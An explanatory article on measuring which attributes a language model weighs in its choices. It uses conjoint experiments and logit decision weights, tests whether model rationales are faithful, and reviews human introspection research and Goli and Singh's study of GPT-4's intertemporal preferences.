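# Using chain-of-thought rationales to reveal which attributes a language model weighs in a decision

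## Decision weights, conjoint experiments and model rationales

A language model that chooses between options can also write down reasons for its choice. Researchers call this text a rationale and read it as evidence of what the choice depended on, such as price, safety or journey length. To check a rationale, they give the same model many similar choices, randomly vary the features of the options, and estimate from the choices alone how much each feature counted. This work draws on older research in marketing on how to measure preferences and in psychology on how well people can explain their own decisions.

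Suppose a user describes two flats to a model. Flat A has the lower rent and slightly better light, and flat B is on a much quieter street. The model picks B and writes that it did so because B is quiet. This reason is true as an account of the choice only if the choice depended on the noise, so that the model would have been less likely to pick B had the two streets been equally noisy. It is not enough that B is quiet and that quiet is a good reason to prefer it, because the model could have written the same sentence after picking B for some other cause, such as its place in the list. A single choice cannot settle whether the reason is true, because that depends on what the model would have chosen in comparisons the user never posed.

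### Estimating what a choice depends on

To pose many choices, researchers can use a conjoint experiment, in which they vary several attributes at once and infer from choices or ratings how much each one counts. An attribute is a feature on which the options differ, such as rent, and its possible values are its levels. A profile is one option, with a level on each attribute. In the typical forced-choice version, each respondent sees two or more profiles and must pick one (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*). The method comes from marketing, where conjoint analysis has been a core technique since the 1970s (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026, *Your Reviews Replicate You*). Political scientists took it up widely after a 2014 paper by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto.

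Random variation matters because attributes are correlated in real listings. Quiet flats tend to cost more, so someone who keeps choosing them will seem not to mind high rents. The researcher can remove this confusion by drawing each attribute's level independently of the others.

The simplest quantity to estimate from such data is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute changes level. If a third of the flats in an experiment have a balcony, and a model picks 60% of the flats with a balcony and 45% of those without, the AMCE of the balcony is 15 percentage points. This subtraction is enough if the levels vary independently and some further assumptions hold. Molitor and colleagues list these assumptions, two of which bear directly on language models. Earlier choices must not affect later ones,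 which a researcher can ensure by starting a new conversation for every pair. The order of the profiles must not matter either, which a researcher has to test by showing the same pair in both orders.

A model will also answer another hundred questions at little cost, which makes it tempting to keep adding choices until an effect looks significant. Molitor and colleagues warn that repeated looks at ordinary confidence intervals invalidate them, and they supply intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. (Their method treats respondents as the independent units. With one model answering everything, it isn't obvious what the unit should be.)

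An attribute can affect a model's decisions and still have an AMCE near zero, because the AMCE is an average. In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) point out that it averages over both the other attributes and the respondents. With a single model as respondent, the second kind of averaging largely drops out, but the first remains. If a balcony adds 10 points to a flat's chances on a quiet street and takes off 10 points on a noisy one, and the two kinds of street are equally common, the balcony's AMCE is zero even though it matters every time. Ham and colleagues found something like this in data from a survey experiment in which 1,396 US citizens had each compared five pairs of hypothetical immigrants. The AMCEs suggested that it made little difference whether an immigrant came from Mexico or from Europe. But when Ham and colleagues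 tested whether this difference in origin mattered in any way at all, given the other attributes, they found that it did. So a model's rationale can be true even if it names an attribute with an AMCE near zero.

### A worked example

An AMCE describes a whole experiment. To say something about one particular choice, researchers need an equation for the choice, and a common one is the logit model:

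$$\operatorname{logit} P(A) = b_0 + \sum_f b_f d_f$$

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P(A) / (1 − P(A)). For each attribute f, the difference d_f is how much better A is than B on that attribute. The coefficient b_f is the decision weight, which measures how strongly a difference on the attribute shifts the choice. The intercept b_0 is any leaning towards A when the two profiles are equal on every attribute, for instance from a habit of picking the first option. Logistic regression finds the values of b that best fit a long series of choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) estimated models' weights this way in *Self-Interpretability*, using decisions between condominiums, loans, vacations and many other things. Xuan and colleagues also used logistic regression, but their models stood in for human shoppers, so the test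 was whether a model's choices matched a particular person's. Testing a model's rationale instead requires comparing it with the model's own choices.

Suppose the weights are 1.2 for price, 0.8 for quiet and 0.3 for light, with no preference for either position. Flat A is better by 1 on price and light, and worse by 2 on quiet. Each attribute contributes to the choice its weight times the difference between the flats on that attribute.

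| Attribute | Decision weight | Difference (A minus B) | Contribution | P(A) if the flats were equal on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 | 0.21 |
| Quiet | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 | 0.82 |
| Light | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 | 0.40 |

The contributions sum to −0.1, so P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or about 0.475, which puts B slightly ahead. Price has the largest weight and favours A, but B is ahead because it is quieter. Quiet has a smaller weight, but the flats differ on it by twice as much as they do on price. The last column shows its effect by occlusion, which means removing or equalising one attribute to see whether the choice changes. If both flats were on equally noisy streets, A would be the clear favourite, with P(A) at 0.82.

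A rationale for choosing B can make several kinds of claim, each of which may be true or false. "I considered price, quiet and light" is a claim about which attributes the model took into account. It is true here, but it would also be true if the model had picked A. "Price matters most to me" is a claim about general weights. It is also true, but it does not explain why B won. "I chose B because it is quieter" is a claim about contribution, and only this one explains the result. The stated driver of a choice is the attribute named in the rationale as mattering most. The revealed driver is the attribute with the largest contribution according to a statistical model fitted to earlier choices. Here the revealed driver is quiet, regardless of what the rationale contains.

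Weights, unlike contributions, also depend on the units of measurement. If the researcher measures price in steps half as large, the weight on price falls from 1.2 to 0.6, which is below the weight on quiet, though no choice has changed. The contribution stays at 1.2 because the difference in price is now twice as many steps. A ranking of weights therefore means little unless the attributes share a scale, and a model that ranks price above quiet may be using a different scale from the researcher's.

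A probability of 0.475 describes how well the equation predicts choices of this kind across many different pairs. It does not mean that the model would pick A in 475 of 1,000 repetitions, because Plunkett and colleagues ran their queries at a sampling temperature of 0. At that setting, a model always takes the most likely next piece of text, so an identical question should get much the same answer each time.

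The equation may also be wrong. It assumes that contributions add up, whereas a model might follow a rule such as "take the cheaper flat unless the street is very noisy". Ham and colleagues note that this kind of misspecification biases the estimates, and that the obvious fix, adding terms for every pair of attributes, can easily produce invalid p-values. When a rationale disagrees with the fitted weights, the weights may still be wrong, so it helps to check how well they predict choices left out of the fitting.

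### Three ways of asking for the reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier words. It therefore matters a great deal whether the model gives its reason before or after its choice.

A user can ask a model to give its reasons before it chooses. Text that a model writes before its answer, and that becomes an input to the answer, is called a chain of thought, and a conjoint study that collects it may be called a "chain-of-thought conjoint". The method is attractive because the stated reasons can affect the choice. If the model writes "B is on a quiet street" and then chooses, those words are among the inputs to the choice. They may still have no effect, because the details of the flats remain in the prompt and may determine the answer whatever the model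 writes in between. The list of reasons may also leave out an attribute that affected the choice. The list also gives little information about weights, since an attribute worth 1.2 and an attribute worth 0.3 each get a line. Asking for reasons may itself change the choice, since a model that has just written a paragraph about noise may weigh noise more heavily than it would have in a one-word answer. Reasons collected this way are evidence about choices made with a list, and whether they also hold for choices made without one needs a separate test.

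The user can instead have the model name the most important attribute along with its choice or just after it. This produces a stated driver, which is a claim about contribution and so closest to what people ordinarily mean by a reason. An attribute named after the choice cannot have influenced it. By then the model has both profiles and its own answer in its context, and anyone with that information could guess that quiet was the driver because B is far ahead on it. A correct answer might be only such a guess, or it might draw on the computation that led to "B", which remains available to the model as it writes the next words. The stated driver alone doesn't distinguish the two. If the required format puts the attribute before the choice, the name becomes an input to the choice, as in a chain of thought. A study that asks for both in one reply should state which comes first.

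The remaining option is to ask for numerical weights in a separate conversation. Plunkett and colleagues did this. Their models never made choices and reported weights in the same context window, which is the text a model has available at one time. A model therefore could not look back at its choices and infer its preferences from them, so its report had to come from something training had left in the model. The reported weights are general. Even a perfect report of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 does not explain why B won until someone multiplies those numbers by the differences between these two flats. The two conversations may also differ in ways that lead the model to weigh the attributes slightly differently when it reports than when it chooses.

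Even when a model makes its choices and reports on them in separate conversations, the report can still come from common knowledge. A model trained on the writings of people who rent flats can generate a report that rent matters a great deal, and the report may be correct only because the model's choices resemble other people's. To address this, Plunkett and colleagues trained models on randomly drawn preferences, which common sense could not predict. Because of this problem, rationales need to be judged by two standards, faithfulness and grounding. Faithfulness is agreement between what a rationale or self-report says influenced a choice and what measurement shows influenced it; some researchers turn it into a formal score. Grounding further requires that the process the report describes also caused the report, so a correct guess about rent is faithful but not grounded.

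### What people can report about their own choices

Psychologists faced the same problem with people half a century ago. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people explain their own judgements, they may report a cause that seems plausible rather than recall how they reached them. In the best known of the studies, passers-by at a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of the 52 participants mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly all of them denied that it had played any part.

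In the logit model, identical stockings differ by zero on every attribute, so no attribute could contribute to the choice. The preference came entirely from position, which the intercept captures in the equation for the flats. A shopper who credited the knit may well have given it weight when buying stockings, perhaps a large one, but it contributed nothing to this choice.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that separates accuracy from self-knowledge. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts about her, among them her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants then rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated .94 with the true effects for ratings of her intelligence, but −.31 for ratings of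 how much they liked her. Observers who never saw the file and only estimated how such facts would influence a person were about as accurate as the participants on both ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could say from a general description of the situation.

This demanding standard applies to language models with little change, but the studies behind it are less solid than their fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the factors they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient causes, in which case people who named something else may have been right that it mattered more. Some participants may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. Critics later reanalysed the job-applicant data and found evidence that people do have some access to their own reasoning.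 Nisbett and Wilson claimed only that such access is not enough for people to answer accurately when asked seconds or minutes later, not that people could never be accurate.

Research on policy capturing is closer to the comparison between rationales and fitted weights. The researcher fits a regression to an expert's judgements to recover the expert's "policy" as a set of weights, then compares these with the weights the expert claims to use. Most of the early subjects were clinical psychologists, who diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, or stockbrokers, who assessed shares from indicators such as growth potential and earnings ratio. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed these studies in 1971 and concluded that self-insight was poor, with serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights in every study that allowed the comparison. Although this conclusion supported their own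 argument, Nisbett and Wilson were struck by how many of the studies found at least some agreement. They attributed the agreement to training, since a clinician who has learned which scores should count can repeat that rule without observing anything about the judgement just made. As controls, they proposed asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or asking what weights an average or ideal colleague would use. Experts would show awareness only if their reported weights were more accurate than those answers. Similar controls would be sensible for a language model, whose training data presumably includes a good deal of advice on how to choose a flat.

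More recent evidence suggests that people report their decision weights more accurately than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, with each option's nine attributes shown in a table. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the reported weights with those fitted to the choices. The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another and .57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted .44 for homes, on average.

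Part of the improvement over older findings may come from how the decision models were fitted. Morris and colleagues object that studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes, as in the logit model above. Only 40% of their own participants did so. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Fitting the wrong procedure to these people underestimates how well they know their own decision process. People who decide by a single attribute can easily report how they chose, and they made up about half the sample in the studies of homes. But leaving them out lowered the averages only a little, to .75, .82 and .52.

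Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outsiders. New participants studied all of one earlier participant's choices and earned a bonus for reporting that person's weights accurately. They did fairly well, but the original participants, who received no bonus, did better, by .17 in average correlation for homes and .25 for films. This result meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove introspection, since people may know things about themselves from past choices that no observer could see.

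The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The shoppers in 1977 failed to notice an influence that nobody would think of as a reason. Participants in 2025 saw the relevant attributes in a table and were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues expect influences to be harder to notice when the attributes are less explicit. Their participants also gave only one set of weights, after the last of the 100 choices, so the high correlations concern general weights. The study did not test how well people can say which attribute decided a particular choice, or what they are weighing while making it.

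## Asking GPT-4 to list its reasons before choosing between sooner and later rewards

Morris and colleagues asked for weights only at the end. A language model can write down reasons during every choice, and Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Intertemporal Preferences?*, collected thousands of rationales this way. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models made by OpenAI, to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger reward later. In part of the study GPT-4 also had to explain its thinking, a procedure that Goli and Singh named "chain-of-thought conjoint". The journal *Marketing Science* published the study as Goli and Singh (2024), *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*

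Goli and Singh wanted to know whether market researchers could survey a model instead of customers. Choices between sooner and later rewards make a good test because economists have spent decades measuring how much larger a reward must be for people to wait for it. These choices also make an unusually simple conjoint experiment, since the options differ on only two attributes, the amount and the delay.

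### The experiment

Every question offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger number of tokens later. (These tokens are an imaginary currency, which Goli and Singh used so that the same question would work in any language.) Even the sooner reward was a month away, because people may treat an immediate reward as a special case. The later reward came between 1 and 36 months after the sooner one, in nine steps, and its size depended on one of seven yearly interest rates between 5% and 200%:

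$$r_2 = 1000\,(1+i)^{d/12}$$

Here r₂ is the later reward, i is the interest rate and d is the gap between the two dates in months. At 25% a year and a gap of 24 months, for instance, the later reward is 1,562 tokens.

Goli and Singh asked the models about all 63 combinations of nine delays and seven interest rates, in 22 languages. GPT-4 answered each question ten times without reasons and ten times with them, so the version with reasons produced 13,860 choices, each with a rationale. The sampling temperature was 1, so the model could answer the same question differently each time.

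Linguists say that German has weak future-time reference because its speakers can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow", whereas English has strong future-time reference because its speakers generally need "will" or "going to". Earlier research had found that people who speak languages with weak future-time reference save more and plan further ahead. Goli and Singh used ten of these languages and twelve with strong future-time reference to see whether the models would show the same difference.

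In the standard version, Goli and Singh told the model to assume that it was a survey participant and to answer only with (1) or (2). Models sometimes respond to such requests that an AI has no preferences. To prevent this, the researchers wrote the model's first reply themselves, so that it appeared to agree to take part, and then asked the question. They restarted from this point for every question so that no choice could affect a later one.

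For the version with reasons, Goli and Singh replaced the ban on explanations with the instruction "Think step by step, and explain your decision". This wording leaves open whether the explanation or the choice comes first, but the inserted reply promised an explanation and then a choice, and GPT-4 typically did list its reasons first. Because choices are hard to extract automatically from free text, they then asked GPT-4 in a second query to print just the option it chose. GPT-4 therefore had its whole rationale as input when it gave the recorded choice, including any conclusion it had already reached. If a rationale ended without a decision, the second query would have forced one.

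### Patience with and without reasons

GPT-4 chose the later reward 16% of the time when it didn't list reasons first and 34.5% of the time when it did. Without reasons, the share ranged from 4.9% in Russian to 29% in Malay. With reasons, the share was higher in most languages, and the languages ranked quite differently. Choices made with reasons also responded more strongly to the interest rate.

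Goli and Singh tested GPT-3.5 only without asking it for reasons. It chose the later reward 22% of the time, whether the interest rate was 5% or 200%. When both rewards came on the same date, it picked the larger one 74% of the time, so it could compare amounts. It seems to have compared the dates first and considered the amounts only when the dates were the same, which economists call a lexicographic preference.

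To compare GPT-4 with people, Goli and Singh estimated its discount rate, δ, the yearly rate at which a reward loses value because it is delayed. The value V of a reward r that arrives d months from now is

$$V = \frac{r}{(1+\delta)^{d/12}}$$

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 has to choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,562 tokens in 25 months, two years later. At an annual discount rate of 0.25, the later reward is worth 1,562 / 1.25², or about 1,000 tokens, at the earlier date, so the two rewards are equally good. At a rate of 1.3, it is worth only 1,562 / 2.3², or about 295 tokens, so the sooner reward is far better. Someone with that rate would demand about 5,290 tokens to wait the extra two years.

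Goli and Singh assumed that the probability of choosing each option depends on its value, with a parameter μ for how noisy the choices are. With a little algebra, their equation becomes a version of the logit model used for the flats:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{later}) = \frac{1}{\mu}\left[\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1} - \frac{d}{12}\ln(1+\delta)\right]$$

Here r₁ is the sooner reward of 1,000 tokens. The decision weight on the logarithm of the amount is 1/μ, and the weight on each year of delay is −ln(1 + δ)/μ. The discount rate δ therefore depends on the ratio of the two weights. It falls if the model gives less weight to delay or more weight to the amount, so a lower δ does not by itself show that delay has lost weight. Since GPT-4 responded more to the interest rate when it gave reasons, at least part of the change probably came from a greater weight on the amount.

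The estimates, as 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

| GPT-4 | Later reward chosen | δ, weak future-time reference | δ, strong future-time reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 16% | 1.72 to 1.95 | 1.95 to 2.21 |
| With reasons | 34.5% | 1.21 to 1.37 | 1.30 to 1.47 |

In the seven studies of people that Goli and Singh use for comparison, every estimate of δ is below 1. GPT-4 was less patient than the people in these studies in both versions, though the gap was smaller with reasons. The estimates without reasons are rather unreliable because the equation puts the point of indifference where the interest rate equals δ, and a δ of about 2 is at the top of the range of rates that Goli and Singh offered, which they had chosen to suit people.

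GPT-4 was more patient in the weak languages, as people are thought to be, but the difference is less certain when it gives reasons. With reasons, the two intervals overlap and their centres are about 0.10 apart. If the two estimates are independent, the intervals' widths imply a standard error of about 0.06 for that gap, so it is not significant at the 5% level. This matters because Goli and Singh use the rationales to explain the difference between languages, and all the rationales come from the version in which that difference is weakest.

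### Turning the rationales into topics

There were too many rationales (13,860) to read individually, so Goli and Singh summarised them with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. LDA treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. For example, a topic about risk would give a high probability to "uncertainty". LDA infers the topics most likely to have produced the words in all the texts and estimates how much of each text comes from each topic.

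The procedure had several steps.

1. Another instance of GPT translated every rationale into English.
2. Goli and Singh split the text into single words in lower case. They removed numbers, words shorter than three letters, and common words such as "the", along with some words specific to the task.
3. They cut each remaining word down to its stem, so that "invest" and "investing" counted as the same word.
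4. They counted how often each stem occurred in each rationale, ignoring word order.
5. They ran LDA on the counts with the number of topics set to four.
6. They looked at the 20 most probable stems in each topic and gave the topics names.

One topic had "risk" and "uncertainti" among its top stems, and Goli and Singh labeled it "risk and uncertainty". Another had "need", "urgent" and "immedi", and they labeled it "urgent and immediate needs". They merged the other two into "investment and opportunity cost", which covers what the tokens could earn if they arrived sooner. One of the merged topics fits that label, since its stems include "money", "invest", "earn" and "opportun". The other also includes "invest", but it consists mostly of stems that would suit any rationale in the study, such as "option", "wait" and "choos".

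As the delay grew, GPT-4 devoted a larger share of its reasons to risk and a smaller share to opportunity cost, while the share for urgency stayed the same. As the interest rate rose, the share for opportunity cost fell, the share for urgency rose, and the share for risk stayed flat. Goli and Singh find these patterns similar to how people might divide their attention, and suggest that the changes with delay could help explain why people discount the near and the distant future at different rates.

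They used a regression to compare the two groups of languages on the same combinations of delay and interest. Rationales in strong languages contained 20.9% less about risk than the average rationale, 8.3% less about urgency and 13.8% more about opportunity cost. From this, they infer that the two groups may differ in patience mainly because of a difference in aversion to risk and uncertainty. They add that other researchers have found that risk-taking by companies and banks differs between the two kinds of country.

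### From topic share to weight

The inference holds only if a topic's share reflects how much that consideration counted in the choice. The most obvious problem is that the difference in risk should have had the opposite effect. A promised payment may never arrive, so risk is normally a reason to take the sooner reward. If GPT-4 gave risk less weight in strong languages, it should have been more patient in them, but it was less patient. The difference in urgency also predicts more patience. Only the difference in opportunity cost fits the result, because a model that thinks more about investing the tokens should want them sooner. Someone who took topic shares at face value would therefore explain the result by opportunity cost rather than risk.

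Goli and Singh's reading could still be right if risk sometimes favours waiting. People who worry about an uncertain future often save for it, and choosing a larger payment later is a kind of saving. But then the reading depends on what the rationales claim about risk, which the procedure discards. It reduces both "there is a risk in waiting" and "there is no risk in waiting" to the stems "risk" and "wait", dropping "no" because it has only two letters. The topic share therefore doesn't show whether the rationales treat risk as a reason for or against waiting.

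The results for interest suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Higher interest made GPT-4 choose the later reward more often, but also write more about urgent needs, which ought to favour the sooner reward. Many of these rationales may have mentioned urgency only to dismiss it, along the lines of "unless you need the tokens now, it is better to wait". Counting words doesn't show whether a consideration decided GPT-4's choice or was raised and dismissed.

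The shares have to add up to one, so if GPT-4 writes more about investment in English, the share of risk falls even if it makes just as many remarks about risk. Another problem is that one of the top stems in the risk topic is "chip", which has no obvious connection with risk but is a natural result of translating "token" into another language and back. If so, the risk topic partly measures which languages have a word for "token" that comes back as "chip", and that could produce a difference between groups of languages. Goli and Singh recognise that the choice of translator might matter and suggest checking the results with another service.

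The experiment varied the amount and the delay of the rewards, so GPT-4's choices can be used to estimate how much weight it gave to each. Every reward was equally certain, so the choices can't be used to estimate a separate weight for risk, which could then be compared with how much GPT-4 wrote about risk. Varying the chance of payment as well, for example between 90% and 100%, would have made that comparison possible, and later conjoint studies do compare what models write with trade-offs measured in this way. Goli and Singh's topic regressions related topics to the delay, the interest rate and the language, but not to the choice that followed, so they didn't test whether GPT-4 was more likely to choose the sooner reward when it wrote more about risk.

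Goli and Singh's overall conclusion is more cautious than their remark about risk aversion. They argue that using GPT directly to measure preferences could mislead, because the answers vary so much with the model and the prompt. They recommend using the topics to find hypotheses, which researchers can then test on people. Goli took the same position in *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses*, a release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Most of the objections above don't apply to this use, since a hypothesis can be worth testing wherever it came from. But the use is modest, because researchers on discounting already considered risk, urgency and opportunity cost, as Goli and Singh partly acknowledge. The new material is in how the topics vary.

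### Why the choices changed

Asking GPT-4 for reasons more than doubled the share of later rewards it chose, so the request affects the choice it is meant to observe. Goli and Singh compare the request to priming, and cite several studies in which introspection changed what people preferred. In one of these, Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students tasted and rated several brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those who just tasted and rated. Wilson and Schooler argued that looking for reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are not the best, which they then rely on when they choose.

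Writing about investment might likewise make GPT-4 give investment more weight. But the analogy is loose, because writing also gives GPT-4 room to do arithmetic, which Wilson and Schooler's students didn't need. In a rationale, it can work out that an offer of "1,562 tokens in 25 months" amounts to 25% a year, whereas without one it has to answer almost at once. Better arithmetic would explain why the choices became more sensitive to interest. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It compared newer models with and without "thinking", the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. With thinking, the models chose more consistently and came closer to maximising expected value, which is the average payoff of an option. In choices between a sure sum and a gamble, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B switched sharply at the point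 where the gamble became worth more on average.

Arithmetic can't fully explain GPT-4's choices, though. After calculating that the offer pays 25% a year, GPT-4 must still decide whether that is enough. It is plenty compared with an ordinary return of about 5%, and so is every rate in the experiment except the lowest. A model that worked this out and acted on it would have taken the later reward in most questions, but GPT-4 took it in about a third. Tak and colleagues also found that, even with thinking, Qwen3-4B needed *less* extra money to accept a longer delay, which is hard to justify by any calculation. The larger Qwen3-8B needed more, as one would expect.

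A researcher could fairly easily separate the two explanations by stating the yearly interest rate in the question and still demanding a one-word answer. If GPT-4 then chose the later reward as often as it did when listing reasons, it must have been failing to do the arithmetic when it answered without them. The rationales might also have contained evidence, since a model that calculates will usually write down numbers, but Goli and Singh removed the numbers before the analysis.

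Another possibility is that GPT-4 became more erratic. Goli and Singh listed the sooner reward first in half of the questions and second in the other half, so a model that chose at random, or always took the first option, would pick the later reward 50% of the time. The rise from 16% to 34.5% is a move towards that rate. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found this kind of behaviour in a small model. They gave it investment choices with a deadline that only one option could meet, and it picked the option that missed the deadline about half the time because of the order of the options. This explanation is unlikely to be the main one for GPT-4, because erratic choices should respond less to the interest rate, and GPT-4's responded more.

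The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a survey participant, so it is also unclear whose preferences the experiment was measuring. One exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) illustrates this.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a model that had just answered a similar series of questions was asked how it knew its answer. It replied that it had no preferences of its own and had calculated a plausible switching point from a model of common human decision-making, in which people are impatient. It gave this explanation after answering, and could have been repeating textbook economics rather than describing how it reached its answer. But models do adjust their patience to the person they are playing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that two small models discounted the future more steeply when they answered as heroin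 users. GPT-4 may likewise have listed the reasons of an imagined participant.

Researchers who don't want the reasons to affect the choice can ask for the choice first. The prompts in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) require the model to give its choice before a confidence level and an explanation of under 50 words. But the prompt on discounting covers two scenarios in one reply, so the explanation of the first choice is in the context when the model makes the second, and could affect it.

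### Newer models

This study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose impatience is now mainly of historical interest. The most similar later test, by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. They concluded that models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people, the opposite of what Goli and Singh found.

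Much of this reversal is due to the people used for comparison. The questionnaire measures discounting with a different parameter, k, where a reward of r that arrives in D days is worth r / (1 + kD) today. Converting each result to the present value of 100 units received a year later puts them all on one scale.

| Respondent | Estimated rate | Value of 100 a year later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without reasons | δ ≈ 1.95 | 34 |
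| GPT-4 with reasons | δ ≈ 1.3 | 43 |
| Qwen3-4B | k = 0.0025 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | k = 0.0016 | 63 |
| People, in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' comparison | k ≈ 0.013 | 17 |
| People, in a Danish study cited by Goli and Singh | δ = 0.28 | 78 |

The conversion is rough, because the questionnaire's delays are all much shorter than a year and its sooner rewards are immediate. The newer models look moderately more patient than GPT-4. The two groups of people differ from each other much more than any of the models do, so whether a model is more or less patient than people depends largely on which group it is compared with.

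Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried the questionnaire with a chain of thought. This made the 4B model more impatient and the 8B model from the same family more patient, so GPT-4's shift towards patience isn't a general effect of writing reasons.

### Classifying reasons that have a direction

LDA was a reasonable choice in 2023, but language models can now classify the rationales directly. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026) used one to classify reasons that people had written. The 86 participants each made 20 choices between monetary lotteries, with real money at stake, and after each choice typed an explanation of how and why they had made it. The resulting 1,720 reports had a median length of 27 words.

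Fuławka and colleagues drew up a list of 47 possible reasons in advance instead of letting topics emerge from the text. Each reason had a description in words and a formal rule that selects one lottery, or neither if the reason doesn't apply. For example, given a choice between a 0.1% chance of €6,000 and a 0.2% chance of €3,000, someone who goes by the largest prize should pick the first lottery, while someone who goes by the chance of winning should pick the second.

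They first checked that language models understood the reasons by asking them which lottery each reason favours in each problem. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, agreed with the formal rules in over 96% of cases. It then read every report once for each reason and rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that the participant had used that reason. They instructed it to ignore any mention of the option chosen.

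The formal rules made it possible to check these ratings against individual choices, since a participant who followed a reason should have picked the lottery it favoured. The model rated a reason above 50 in 37% of cases when it favoured the lottery the participant had picked, but in only 2.4% when it favoured the other lottery. Fuławka and colleagues counted a reason as present if its rating was at least 80. A majority vote among the reasons present matched the participant's choice 95% of the time.

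Applying this approach to GPT-4 would show which option each reason favors and link reasons to individual choices, which LDA can't do. Consider the choice between 1,000 tokens now and 1,562 tokens in two years. At a 5% annual return, 1,000 tokens would grow to about 1,103 in two years, so the later reward is better. If GPT-4 took the sooner reward and cited the chance to invest it, that reason would make sense only if the investment returned more than 25% a year. LDA would group this rationale under opportunity cost with every other rationale that mentions investing.

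The 95% is evidence that the model read the reports correctly, but not that the reasons produced the choices. A participant who chose on a whim and then wrote a sensible justification would also pass the check. Telling the model to ignore the stated choice can't solve this problem, because a justification almost always reveals which option it supports. Fuławka and colleagues could predict 84% of choices from a numerical summary of the text, without identifying any reasons. Reports also contained a median of seven reasons, and the majority vote gives every reason the same weight.

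Fuławka and colleagues ran a stronger test by using the reasons to predict choices whose reports they had set aside. They counted how often participants gave each reason for a particular problem and used the counts to predict other people's choices on it. These predictions were right 76.3% of the time, compared with 73.1% and 74.8% for two versions of prospect theory, the standard psychological model of risky choice. The researchers also made the same kind of prediction without the reports, using every reason that agreed with the choice. Predictions from the written reasons were as accurate or slightly more accurate, by up to 3.5 percentage points, and used far fewer reasons. So the reports contained some information about how people decide that the choices alone did not.

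Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that writing a report might influence how people think. Their participants' choices had a correlation of .87 with those in a large earlier study without reports, so any distortion was probably small. But these people explained each choice after making it, whereas GPT-4 wrote its reasons first. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* is closer to GPT-4's situation because it uses 44,038 transcripts of people who spoke their thoughts aloud while choosing between risky options. Language models that analysed these transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models did. However, the words that precede a choice may predict it without affecting it, both in people and in GPT-4. To find out whether they have an effect, researchers would need to delete or change a reason and see whether the choice changes.

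## Measuring a model's trade-offs from its choices and comparing them with what it says

A researcher can run a conjoint experiment on a language model for two purposes. One is to measure how the model itself trades attributes off against each other, for instance because people are going to let it book their hotels. The other is to use the model as a cheap substitute for human respondents, in which case its choices are useful only if they match people's choices. The prompts can look almost the same, and Goli and Singh's study of delayed rewards had elements of both purposes. But when researchers measure the model itself, a rationale is the model's account of its own choice and should agree with the model's own weights. When the model imitates a respondent, it writes the rationale on someone else's behalf, and it is not obvious whose weights the rationale should agree with.

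### What a model will pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied the model's own trade-offs in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They took their attributes from a 2015 survey by Masiero, Heo and Pan about a medium-sized hotel in Hong Kong. A room looks out on the city or the harbour and is on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor. Access to the hotel club, wine and beer in the free mini bar, a smartphone for the guest, and the right to cancel are each either included or not. The price is one of five between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. These options combine into 480 different rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices.

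In the prompt, Reusens and colleagues told the model that it was the assistant of a user who relied on it for all decisions. They described the two rooms and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They report results for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at a temperature of 0. They fitted a multinomial logit to each model's choices. With two options, this is the same logit model as in the example of the flats.

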